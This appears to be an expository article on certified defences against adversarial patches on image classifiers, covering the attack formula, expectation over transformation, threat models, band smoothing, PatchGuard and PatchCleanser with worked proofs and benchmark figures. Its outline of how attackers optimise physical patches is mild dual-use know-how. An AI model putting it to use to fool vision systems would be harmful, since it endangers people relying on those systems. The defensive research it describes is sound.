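# Defending image classifiers against adversarial patches with several observations or assumptions about the attacker

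## What an adversarial patch is and what a defender may know

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image, often a printable sticker, whose pixels an attacker chooses freely to make an image classifier give a wrong answer. An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label, such as "banana" or "speed limit 50", from a fixed list. It is a function $f$ whose input is an array of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The network computes a score for every label from this array and returns the label with the highest score.

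Patches work on physical objects as well as on image files. Someone who can stick a piece of paper to a road sign can attempt the attack without access to the computer that runs the classifier. Researchers have developed two main kinds of defence. Some compare the classifier's predictions across several observations of the same object, such as copies of one image with different parts hidden, successive video frames, or photographs from new camera positions. Others rely on assumptions about the attacker, such as that the patch covers at most 2% of the image or that its texture looks unnatural. Many defences combine the two, since a defender who wants to hide the patch needs some idea of how large it is.

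### The patch attack

Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced this form of the attack in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it, and VGG16, a standard neural network, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table and took another photograph, the network labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in plain view.

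Most earlier attacks changed every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Brown and colleagues instead made a visible patch that works on scenes the attacker has never seen, so one person can compute it and others can print it. They trained a single patch against five networks, and in another test they trained on four and attacked a fifth. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, was much less effective than the patches.

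Their explanation was that a classifier must give one label to an image containing many things, so it learns to pick out the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, doubted this. They computed which pixels would have to change to restore the correct label, and in some images few of those pixels were in the patch. The obvious defence of searching for the region that most influenced the label may therefore miss the patch.

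Karmon and colleagues also wrote the attack as a formula that is still in use. With $p$ for the patch, it reads

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the patched one. The mask $m$ is an array the size of the image, with a 1 at every pixel the patch occupies and a 0 everywhere else. The array $p$ holds the patch's pixel values, and $\odot$ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The term $(1-m)\odot x$ sets the original pixels under the patch to 0, and adding $m \odot p$ puts the patch's pixels in their place. All other pixels stay the same. In the experiments of Karmon and colleagues, the patch measured 42 by 42 pixels in a 299 by 299 image, about 2% of the area. *TAPDreamer* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, uses the same formula.

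The attacker can therefore change the pixels inside $m$ by any amount, but cannot change any outside it. Small-perturbation attacks, in contrast, can change every pixel, but each by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. Defences against patches exploit the pixels that the attacker cannot change.

To find $p$, an attacker who has the network's weights starts from an arbitrary pattern and computes the gradient of a loss $L(f(x'), y)$, which grows as the network's output moves away from the true label $y$. The attacker changes each patch pixel by a small step in the direction given by the gradient, clips the values to the range 0 to 1, and repeats. This works well for a single image and position, but the resulting patch is brittle. Karmon and colleagues optimised patches this way, allowing pixel values outside the printable range, and found that shifting a patch by one pixel brought back the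 original label with high confidence.

### Why a physical patch needs averaging

In a digital attack the attacker edits the image file itself, while in a physical attack the attacker changes an object that a camera then records. A physical attacker cannot place a sticker with one-pixel precision. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) divides a physical attack into four steps, which are computing the pattern, manufacturing it, capturing the image, and attacking the model. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the pattern degrades during manufacture and capture. A coarse printer or rough paper loses detail, and then light, weather, blur, distance, angle and camera quality distort what is left.

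The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The attacker optimises the average effect over many distortions:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\,L\big(f(A(p, x, t)),\, y\big)\big]$$

$T$ is a distribution of transformations that the attacker expects, such as rotations and changes of scale, position and lighting. For each transformation $t$ drawn from $T$, the function $A$ applies $t$ to the patch and pastes the result into the image, so that $A(p,x,t) = (1-m_t)\odot x + m_t \odot p_t$, where $m_t$ and $p_t$ are the transformed mask and patch. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. The attacker cannot compute it exactly, so at every step they draw a fresh sample of transformations and follow the gradient averaged over that sample.

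This version pushes the classifier towards any wrong label. Brown and colleagues instead targeted the label "toaster" by maximising its log-probability. They also averaged over training images, so their patch works against unfamiliar backgrounds.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on whole objects. They 3D-printed a turtle whose surface pattern they had optimised to make a classifier label it "rifle", and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. A baseball optimised to be labelled "espresso" was less effective, with 59 photographs given the target label, 31 given another wrong label and 10 labelled correctly.

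Making an attack robust to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object. Brown and colleagues advised readers who printed their sticker to keep it within 20 degrees of vertical. The sticker had to fill a large part of the picture to work against a phone app that they had not trained on.

The transformations can also be changes in the camera's state, meaning its position and direction. *Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) writes the objective as an average over these states, which makes the flat rotations and shifts of Brown and colleagues a special case. Optimising over many states gives a view-robust patch. A patch with a high average can still fail from some viewpoints, and researchers dispute how much a defender can gain from those viewpoints.

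### Partial views and new images

A partial view is a copy of one image with part of it hidden or cropped away. Suppose the defender blanks out a region $h$, an array with a 1 at every hidden pixel. If $h$ covers the whole patch, then

$$(1-h)\odot x' = (1-h)\odot x$$

and $p$ has dropped out of the equation. The copy is the same as if there had never been an attack, whatever the attacker drew. The trouble is that the defender does not know where the patch is, so has to try many positions and then work out which copies to trust. Hiding pixels also removes honest evidence. A partial view contains nothing about the scene that the first image lacked.

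A new image, taken at another time or from another viewpoint, can contain information that the first image lacked. An image from the side may show the handle of a mug that was hidden from the front. The patch may appear slanted, smaller or half in shadow, or it may be out of sight. It may also stay fully visible, and an attacker who used EOT has prepared it for such changes in appearance. Two frames of a still object from a fixed camera also count as new images, but they may differ by little more than sensor noise.

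Each partial view requires another run of the classifier, which any system with spare computing power can do. A new viewpoint requires a camera or an object that can move, and time to move it. Wu and colleagues call a defence passive if it works on whatever image arrives, and they propose an active defence, which chooses where to look next. They criticise passive defences for treating each image in isolation and relying on prior knowledge of the attacker.

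### What the defender assumes about the attacker

Prior knowledge of a patch's size, shape, number or position restricts the mask $m$ in the patch formula. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), a defence that hides parts of the image, mainly considers one square patch that may lie anywhere, and assumes the defender has a conservative estimate of its size. It also analyses rectangles of varying proportions and pairs of patches. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes one contiguous square by default. Some applications restrict the position further. *CAAP* (2026), an attack on palmprint recognition, places the patch on the palm because that is what the scanner records.

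Other assumptions concern the patch's content $p$. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) describes defences that look for regions with high entropy (roughly, irregular and unpredictable pixel values), regions that are statistical outliers within the image, or concentrations of fine, high-frequency detail. Attackers can try to defeat these assumptions. Brown and colleagues made a version of their patch that resembled a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign, but the disguised patch had to be larger. Karmon and colleagues report that it had to cover about 35% of the image to work in about 90% of the tested conditions, compared with about 10% for the plain patch. An assumption about appearance is therefore more useful to a defender who can also limit the patch's size.

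A defender may also assume something about the algorithm that generated the patch. Defenders do this, often without saying so, when they train a network on patches from one known attack and hope that patches from other attacks will resemble them. The last common assumption is about the attacker's goal. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs one particular wrong label, such as the identity of a certain employee, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

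Restrictions on $m$ have a practical advantage over the rest because a defender can list every position that a square of a given size can occupy and check a defence against all of them. There is no comparable list of everything that looks natural, or of every algorithm somebody might invent.

### What the attacker knows about the defence

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A limit on patch size restricts the attacker's capabilities, but doesn't specify whether the attacker knows the limit or knows that there is a defence. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker who can use only one square patch of bounded size, but may know the classifier's weights and every detail of the defence.

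Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming in general that the attacker knows how the defense works. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a system must stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as new random choices for each image, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

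A white-box attack uses the classifier's architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such information but may be able to submit images and see the outputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is fully specified, to defeat the whole defended system. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines white-box knowledge broadly enough to include adaptive attacks, but patch papers often use the term for access to the classifier alone. An attacker with all the network's weights can optimise a patch against it without knowing about the masking step that will hide the patch. Such an attack is white-box in this narrower sense but not adaptive, and Carlini and colleagues regard a defence's success against non-adaptive attacks as very limited evidence of robustness.

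They also ask for fairness to the defender. If a defender claims protection against patches covering up to 2% of the image, an attack with a 5% patch does not refute the claim, though it may show that the defence is of little practical use.

### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the system classifies correctly. If the system has a defence, it has to be running during the measurement, because hiding parts of an image can cause the system to misclassify it.

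Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. For the same patches, the rate depends on how that goal is defined. Karmon and colleagues put patches with valid pixel values on 100 test images. The network gave the target label with at least 90% confidence in 28.3% of attempts. It ranked the target label first in 74.1% and stopped predicting the original label in 78.9%.

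Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the system provably returns the correct label under every patch in the threat model. For an image $x$ with label $y$, *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) requires the defended classifier to return $y$ for every $x'$ in the set of allowed patched versions of $x$. That set is far too large to test every image in it, so the proof has to rely on the structure of the defence.

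*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies PatchCleanser to a network trained to handle images with hidden regions, and tests it on 2,000 traffic-sign images. It assumes the attacker can place one square patch, covering 2.4% of the pixels, anywhere in the image.

| Result for the defended network | Images | Share |
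|---|---|---|
| Correct without an attack (clean accuracy) | 1,874 | 93.7% |
| Correct under the one attack tried | 1,714 | 85.7% |
| Proved correct under every allowed patch (certified accuracy) | 1,200 | 60.0% |

The attack optimised a patch for each image against the undefended network, so it was white-box but not adaptive. If it corrected no answers by accident, it overturned 160 of the 1,874 correct ones, a success rate of 8.5%. On the 1,200 certified images no allowed patch can ever succeed. Another 514 images withstood this attack without having a certificate, and a better attack might overturn some or all of them. In the worst case the success rate would rise to 674 out of 1,874, or 36.0%, with no change to the defence. The accuracy under the worst allowed patches therefore lies somewhere between the two measured figures:

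$$60.0\% \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; 85.7\%$$

Certified accuracy is the lower bound because it accounts for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Accuracy under any attack that someone has run is an upper bound, and a stronger attack can only lower it. The gap between the two can be large. With an ordinarily trained network inside the same defence, Saxena and colleagues certified 4.8% of the images, while 74.6% were still classified correctly under attack. A low certified accuracy may therefore be due to a weak system or only to a weak proof method.

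A certificate applies only to the stated threat model, so it does not cover even a slightly larger patch. The proof also requires the true label, which is known for images in a test set but not for those from a camera on the road. Xiang and colleagues therefore treat certified accuracy as an estimate of how robust a system will be in use, not as a guarantee for any individual image it encounters. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that attack success rates are not comparable across threat models, and the same is true of certified accuracies. For example, the 62.1% that Xiang and colleagues reached on ImageNet (everyday photographs in 1,000 classes) against patches of 2% of the pixels cannot be ranked against 60.0% on traffic signs with patches of 2.4%.

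## Voting over fragments of one image

If a defender cuts an image into many small fragments and classifies each one separately, a small patch reaches only a few of them, and the others get the same labels as they would without an attack. The patch's size limits how many fragments it can reach, however the attacker designs it. So the defender only has to assume that there is one patch and that it is no larger than some maximum.

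Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, turned this idea into a provable defence. They started from randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common answer. An earlier version kept a few scattered pixels in each copy and blanked out the rest. Against a patch, keeping a block of neighbouring pixels works better. The attacked pixels are all next to each other, so a block is less likely to include any of them. In an 8 by 8 image with a 3 by 3 patch, four scattered pixels include at least one patch pixel 46% of the time, while a 2 by 2 block does so 25% of the time. Neighbouring pixels also show more of an object than scattered ones do.

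Keeping neighbouring pixels makes random sampling unnecessary. There are about $4 \times 10^{73}$ ways to choose 45 pixels from an image of 784, so a defender can only sample them. An image 32 pixels wide has only 32 vertical bands of a given width, and Levine and Feizi classify them all, hence the "(de)" in the method's name. The vote count is then exact, and the certificate has no probability of error. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 photographs in ten classes, using all the bands instead of a sample raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4%.

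### From bands to a vote

The version that worked best uses vertical bands, and it runs as follows.

1. Choose a band width $b$. Keep the $b$ columns that start at the first column and replace every other pixel with a "null" value, which uses extra colour channels so that the network cannot confuse it with black.
2. Run the base classifier, a network that has learned from images with only one band visible. It votes for every label whose score passes a threshold, so it can vote for several labels or abstain.
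3. Repeat this for bands starting at every other column. A band that runs off the right edge continues at the left, so an image $w$ columns wide gives $w$ bands.
4. Count the votes and return the label with the most. In a tie, the label that comes first in the list wins.

Letting the network abstain helps when many fragments are empty. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a black background, threshold voting, which allows abstention, certified 53.2% of images, compared with 22.2% when the network had to assign exactly one label to each band. On CIFAR-10, where few bands are empty, the difference was less than one percentage point.

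### How large a lead is enough

Let $m$ now be the width of the patch in columns (in the patch formula, $m$ was the mask). A patch whose left edge is at column $i$ occupies columns $i$ to $i+m-1$. A band starting at column $x$ occupies columns $x$ to $x+b-1$. The two overlap exactly when

$$i-b+1 \;\le\; x \;\le\; i+m-1$$

This range contains $m+b-1$ starting positions, so the patch touches at most that many bands. It leaves the remaining bands unchanged.

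The worst that can happen in a touched band is that a vote for the correct label $c$ becomes a vote for a rival $c'$. That takes one vote from $c$ and gives one to $c'$, so the lead shrinks by two. If $n_c$ and $n_{c'}$ are the vote counts on the clean image, no patch of this width can change the result when

$$n_c > n_{c'} + 2(m+b-1) \quad \text{for every other label } c'$$

A lead of exactly $2(m+b-1)$ is also enough if $c$ comes before $c'$ in the list, because the attacker can force at most a tie, which $c$ wins.

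For CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi used $b=4$ against patches with $m=5$. Such a patch can corrupt $5+4-1=8$ of the 32 votes, so the correct label's lead must exceed 16. If it leads 25 to 7, the worst patch makes the vote 17 to 15 and the correct label still wins, but a lead of 24 to 8 can become a 16 to 16 tie. The correct label needs fewer votes when the other votes are spread over several labels. With 20 votes and no rival above 3, it leads by at least 17 and the image is certified.

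Only the proof uses the patch size, not the network or the vote, so a defender can run one system and work out afterwards which images it certifies against patches of 2, 5 or 9 columns. In Levine and Feizi's tests on CIFAR-10, the best band width hardly depended on the patch size. Against 5 by 5 patches, their method reached 83.8% clean and 57.6% certified accuracy, compared with 47.8% and 30.3% for the previous certified method.

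The proof for vertical bands assumes a limit only on the patch's width, which an attacker can exceed by cutting a sticker into a wide, short strip. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, tested strips with about the same area as a 5 by 5 square. A strip 24 pixels wide and one pixel high touches 27 of the 32 bands, so certification would require a lead of more than 54 votes, which is impossible with only 32 bands. Certified accuracy fell close to zero, and they concluded that column smoothing is not a general patch defence. Square blocks avoid this problem but require one fragment for every pixel position. Certifying 10,000 CIFAR-10 images took 788 seconds with blocks and 28 seconds with bands.

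Lin, Sheikholeslami and colleagues returned to sampling in *Certified robustness against adversarial patch attacks via randomized cropping*. They classify random crops of the image and take the majority vote, again relying on the patch reaching only some of the pixels. Their method is particularly effective when the patch appears rotated or stretched, as it would when stuck on a real object.

### Getting all the votes from one run

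Band smoothing runs the network 224 times on a 224-pixel-wide ImageNet picture. A network with small receptive fields can produce a similar set of local votes in a single run. A value's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it. In ResNet-50, each of the final local features has a receptive field of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the whole picture, so even a small patch can affect most of them. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on 5,000 ImageNet images in *PatchGuard*. An optimised patch covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of wrong local predictions from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the final answer was wrong for 99.9% of the images.

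BagNet has much smaller receptive fields. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built it from ResNet-50 in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* to make a network's decisions easier to explain. They replaced many of the 3 by 3 filters, which spread information between neighbouring positions, with 1 by 1 filters. When each feature depended on only 33 by 33 pixels, BagNet's five highest-scoring labels included the correct one for 87.6% of ImageNet images.

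Small receptive fields limit how many local scores a patch can affect, but an ordinary network averages those scores, so one very large score can dominate the result. A defence therefore also has to limit how much each score can influence the result.

*Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) uses a function to squeeze every score into the range from −1 to 1. If a patch reaches $k$ scores, it can at worst make each of them −1 for the correct label and 1 for a rival. The image is certified if the correct label leads by more than $2k$ on the scores the patch cannot reach.

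Metzen and Yatsura's BagCert goes further, rounding each score to 0 or 1 and training the network directly to widen the lead. Rounding has no useful gradient, so during training they use the gradient of a smooth curve instead.

BagCert also has a sharper proof. Requiring a lead of more than twice the number of votes the patch touches assumes that all of those votes had gone to the correct label, but often some were already wrong. Metzen and Yatsura give an example with a lead of 5 and a patch that can reach 3 scores. The image fails the simple rule, which requires a lead of more than 6. But those three scores had contributed only 1 to the lead, and the rest had contributed 4. Even if the patch turns the three into a deficit of 3, the correct label stays ahead by 1. Checking each patch position in this way raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 18.9% to 22.9% against patches covering 2%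 of the pixels, with no change to the network. On CIFAR-10, the strongest BagCert model certified 60% of images against 5 by 5 patches, with 86% clean accuracy, and took 43 seconds for 10,000 images.

### Removing suspicious evidence

Clipping and rounding leave the attacker's scores in the total. PatchGuard tries to delete them, using the fact that they must all lie close together. For each label, its procedure, called robust masking, takes the grid of local scores and sets the negative ones to zero. It then slides a square window across the grid, deletes the scores inside the window where their sum is largest, and adds up the rest. The classifier outputs the label with the largest remaining sum.

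The window has to be big enough to hold every score that a patch could reach. With receptive fields $r$ pixels wide and spaced $s$ pixels apart, its side is

$$\left\lceil \frac{m+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

The window's side length is the earlier band count divided by the spacing, rounded up. For a 32-pixel patch, 17-pixel receptive fields and a spacing of 8, the window measures 6 by 6 in a grid of 26 by 26, so the patch can affect about 5% of the scores. With bands 19 pixels wide, the same patch touches 50 of the 224 bands, or 22%.

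The proof shows that a patch cannot raise a wrong label's total above $t$, the evidence for that label outside the window that the patch controls. Suppose the attacker creates any amount of evidence $e$ inside the window. If the defence deletes that window, $t$ remains. If it deletes a different one, that window must have held evidence $e' \ge e$, because the defence deletes the strongest window, and $t+e-e' \le t$ remains. The attacker can also erase all the correct label's evidence inside the window, after which the defence deletes the strongest window that is left. The image is certified if the correct label still has the largest sum after both losses, for every possible patch position.

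By default, PatchGuard deletes a window for every label even when there is no attack. This lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 95.5% to 95.0% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Evidence for a real object is usually spread over many positions, so losing one window rarely changes the prediction. The system took 16.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 11.8 for an undefended ResNet-50 and 388 for band smoothing.

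### Why transformers suit fragments

All these defences used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring pixels, layer by layer. Such a network processes every pixel even when most of the image is blank, and it needs several layers to connect the two ends of a visible band. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square tiles and turns each tile into a list of numbers, called a token, that also records the tile's position. At every layer, each token can exchange information with every other token, however far apart their tiles are.

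A transformer accepts any number of tokens, so Salman and colleagues leave out the tiles that are completely hidden. With 16-pixel tiles, a band 19 pixels wide touches two or three of the image's 14 columns of tiles, and the network skips the rest. Each remaining token carries its position, and skipping the hidden tiles barely changes accuracy on the bands.

One experiment changed only the base classifier in Levine and Feizi's voting procedure to isolate the effect of the network. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had 51.5% clean accuracy and 18.3% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the pixels. ViT-S, a transformer of similar size, had 63.5% and 31.6%. The time for a batch of 1,024 images fell from 149.5 seconds to 14.0.

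Using only every tenth band saved more time. Both the number of votes and the number that a patch can corrupt fall about tenfold, so certified accuracy drops only slightly. A larger transformer, ViT-B, then took 3.2 seconds per batch instead of 31.5, and its certified accuracy fell from 38.3% to 36.9%. An undefended ResNet-50 took 0.67 seconds.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

The results in the table below date from 2020 and 2021 and are now of historical interest. The first four rows come from the comparison in *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). That comparison leaves out BagCert and the smoothed transformers, so the other rows use figures from Metzen and Yatsura and from Salman and colleagues. Where a method has several versions, the clean accuracy is for the one set up for 2% patches.

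| Method | Clean | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| (De)randomized smoothing | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| PatchGuard with bands | 43.6% | 19.7% | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| BagCert | – | – | 22.9% | – |
| Smoothed ViT-B, 19-pixel bands | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% |
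| Smoothed ViT-B, 37-pixel bands | 73.2% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.1% |

The first four rows match the figures that Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues published in 2020, so they show how the methods performed then. At least one of these figures is lower than its method can achieve. Salman and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 overfits badly when trained on bands, and that stopping training earlier raises band smoothing from 14.0% to 18.3%. The gap between the two BagNet defences is partly due to training, since PatchGuard's network was trained with the proof in mind and Clipped BagNet's was trained conventionally. PatchGuard also uses a separate setting for each patch size, while each smoothed transformer is a single system certified against all three sizes.

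### What a small fragment leaves out

A fragment often holds too little of the object to identify it. A band through the middle of a dog may show only fur, which also fits a wolf or a rug. In the PatchGuard measurements, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of ImageNet images correctly, and an undefended BagNet 56.5%. Adding robust masking lowers this to 54.6%. Nearly all of the loss therefore comes from BagNet's restriction to small regions, and only about two points from the evidence that masking deletes. On ImageNette, BagNet is less than four points below ResNet-50, presumably because a fragment is more often enough to choose among ten classes than among a thousand.

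Larger fragments are easier to classify, but a patch touches more of them. In Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST, whose images are 28 columns wide, widening the bands from 2 to 9 pixels raised clean accuracy from 96.8% to 98.8% but lowered certified accuracy from 53.2% to 8.2%. A 5-pixel patch touches 13 of the 9-pixel bands, so the correct label needs a lead of more than 26 votes out of 28.

On ImageNet there is more room to widen the bands. When Salman and colleagues widened them from 19 to 37 pixels, the lead needed against a 32-pixel patch rose from more than 100 votes to more than 136, out of 224. Certified accuracy stayed at 38% because the wider bands also gave more correct votes. The vote still lowers clean accuracy by nearly nine points, from 81.8% for the same ViT-B without a defence to 73.2%. Salman and colleagues point out that 73.2% is only three points below an ordinary ResNet-50,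 but the undefended ViT-B is the fairer comparison.

With 19-pixel bands, the transformer classifies 69.3% of images correctly and can certify 38.3%. For the 31% it gets right but can't certify, the correct label wins the vote by too small a margin for the proof. A tighter proof like BagCert's might certify some of those images.

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) divides certified defences into those with small receptive fields, where it places band smoothing, and those that cover the patch with masks. It treats the masking defence PatchCleanser as the state of the art. A mask only has to be large enough to hide the patch, so it leaves most of the object visible to the classifier. CertMask, a masking defence by Lyu and colleagues, certifies 75.5% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser, and both have a clean accuracy of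 about 84%.

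## Masking every place a patch could be

A mask that covers the patch removes every attacked pixel, but the defender does not know where the patch is. A defender who knows only the patch's size can mask each possible location in a separate copy of the image and compare the classifier's predictions. At least one copy will contain no attacked pixels, but the defender still has to work out which one.

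### Raising an alarm

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) uses this comparison to detect attacks. To detect a 5 by 5 patch, it slides a 7 by 7 grey square across the image one pixel at a time and classifies the image at each position. For a 28 by 28 MNIST digit, this gives a 22 by 22 grid of predictions. Because the square is two pixels wider than the patch, it hides the patch completely at nine neighbouring positions, wherever the patch is, and these form a 3 by 3 block in the grid.

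In the simplest version, each 3 by 3 block votes for a label if all nine of its answers agree, and otherwise abstains. If every vote is for the same label, the system returns that label. If two labels receive votes, it raises an alarm. There is always one block that the attacker cannot influence, and it votes for the true label as long as the classifier is still correct when a grey square covers part of the image. So if the attacker creates votes for a wrong label, the system raises the alarm, and otherwise it returns the true label.

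This gives a certificate. If every block votes for the correct label on the clean image, at least one block still does after any one patch is added, so the output is either the correct label or an alarm. McCoyd and colleagues tested a relaxed version of the vote, which drops the lowest of the nine confidence scores and requires the average of the rest to pass a threshold. A high threshold produces few false alarms but also few certificates. On CIFAR-10, one setting gave 92.4% clean and 43.8% certified accuracy, and another gave 78.8% and 77.6%. Clean accuracy here counts false alarms as errors.

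An attacker can still set off the alarm at will. Xiang and colleagues point out that a driverless car has nobody to hand control to, so a sticker that only makes the system refuse to answer may be a successful attack.

### Recovering the label with a second mask

Xiang and colleagues designed PatchCleanser to return a label every time. Suppose that it classifies 36 masked copies of a photograph, labeling 35 "cat" and one "dog". Counting votes cannot determine whether the photograph shows a dog with a patch that only one mask covered, or a cat with no patch that looks like a dog once a mask hides its ears.

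PatchCleanser tests whether the first mask covered the patch by adding a second mask, in each position in turn, to the copy that got the odd label. If the first mask covered the patch, no attacked pixels are left, and hiding another part of the image should not change the label. If the first mask missed the patch, one of the second masks will cover it and bring back the true label, so the labels will differ.

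The full procedure needs a collection of masks, called a mask set. For every allowed patch, at least one mask in the set must fully cover it.

1. Classify the image once with each mask. If all the answers agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, find the most common label. Take each mask that gave a different label, and classify the image again with that mask and every mask in the set together. If all these answers agree, return their label.
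3. If no dissenting mask passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

### Why the answer cannot be wrong

Let $h_i$ be the region that mask $i$ hides, and write the one-mask and two-mask answers as

$$F_i(x) = f\big((1-h_i)\odot x\big), \qquad F_{ij}(x) = f\big((1-h_i)\odot(1-h_j)\odot x\big)$$

Using the same mask twice changes nothing, so $F_{ii} = F_i$. The proof requires one condition, which Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness. On the clean image $x$, the classifier must give the true label $y$ under every pair of masks:

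$$F_{ij}(x) = y \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

Now let an attacker add any allowed patch, producing $x'$. Some mask $a$ covers it. With mask $a$ in place, the patched image and the clean image are identical, so for every second mask $j$

$$F_{aj}(x') = F_{aj}(x) = y$$

The procedure can stop at any of its three steps, and the label is correct each time.

- **It stops at step 1.** All the one-mask answers agree, and one of them is $F_a(x') = y$. The shared label is therefore $y$.
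- **It stops at step 2, with dissenting mask $i$.** All the answers $F_{ij}(x')$ agree. One of the second masks is $a$, and $F_{ia}(x') = y$ because the order of the masks does not matter. The shared label is again $y$.
- **It stops at step 3.** Suppose that the most common label is wrong. Then mask $a$, whose answer is $y$, is one of the dissenters. Every second mask also gives $y$, so mask $a$ passes the test in step 2 and the procedure would have stopped there. The most common label must therefore be $y$.

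The argument holds whatever the patch looks like and whatever the attacker knows. It also doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so PatchCleanser works with any classifier. To certify a test image, the defender runs the classifier on the clean image under every pair of masks and checks that every prediction is correct. If any prediction is wrong, the image is not certified, although it may still be safe in practice.

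### Counting the masks

A 24 by 24 mask has about 40,000 possible positions on a 224-pixel-wide ImageNet picture, so PatchCleanser uses fewer, larger masks. Let $w$ be the width of the image, $m$ the width of the patch and $n$ the number of masks the defender can afford along each side. Neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart, where

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{w-m+1}{n} \right\rceil, \qquad \text{mask width} = m+s-1$$

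The extra $s-1$ pixels close the gaps. If a patch starts up to $s-1$ pixels after a mask starts, it still ends inside that mask, and if it starts $s$ pixels after, the next mask covers it.

Saxena and colleagues use this construction on traffic signs 32 pixels wide, with a 5 by 5 patch and six masks per side. The step is $\lceil 28/6 \rceil = 5$ pixels, and each mask is $5+5-1 = 9$ pixels wide. The masks start at columns 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 23, with the last one moved back to fit inside the image. A patch on columns 9 to 13 just fits under the mask on columns 5 to 13, and a patch on columns 10 to 14 fits under the next mask.

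Using the same six positions vertically gives 36 masks. These form $36 \times 35/2 = 630$ pairs, which together with the 36 single masks makes 666 predictions. A certificate requires all 666 to be correct on the clean image. In use, the system stops after the first 36 predictions if they agree.

### How well PatchCleanser works

On ImageNet, the best version of PatchCleanser has a clean accuracy of 83.9% when set up to defend against patches covering 2% of the pixels, compared with 84.8% for the same transformer without a defence. The loss is small because of the two-round test. A mask that hides something important may cause a wrong answer in the first round, but the classifier rarely repeats that answer under all the second masks.

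Xiang and colleagues also attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with patches optimised against the undefended network. With 100 optimisation steps at one random location, PatchCleanser classified 77.2% of the images correctly. With 200 steps and ten locations, accuracy fell to 69.9%. The certified accuracy on the same images was 63.6%.

The share of images that can be certified varies widely between classes. PatchCleanser certified every test image of some classes, including hamsters and African hunting dogs, but only 4% of the images of Appenzeller dogs and of screens. Small objects are harder to certify because a mask, or the patch itself, can cover them completely, and no choice of masks can recover an object that the patch has covered.

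The defender can protect against a wider range of patches by adding masks. Six mask shapes are enough to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, from long strips to squares. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against all these rectangles, compared with 68.2% against squares alone. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two separate 1% patches, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% patch.

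### The cost of running the masks

With 36 masks, PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per ImageNet picture, about 40 times as long as the undefended transformer. With only four masks it took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. Fewer masks have to be larger, and for a 32-pixel patch the formula gives a width of 64 pixels with 36 masks and 128 pixels with four. Each 128-pixel mask hides a third of the picture, and certification requires the classifier to label the picture correctly with two masks applied at once.

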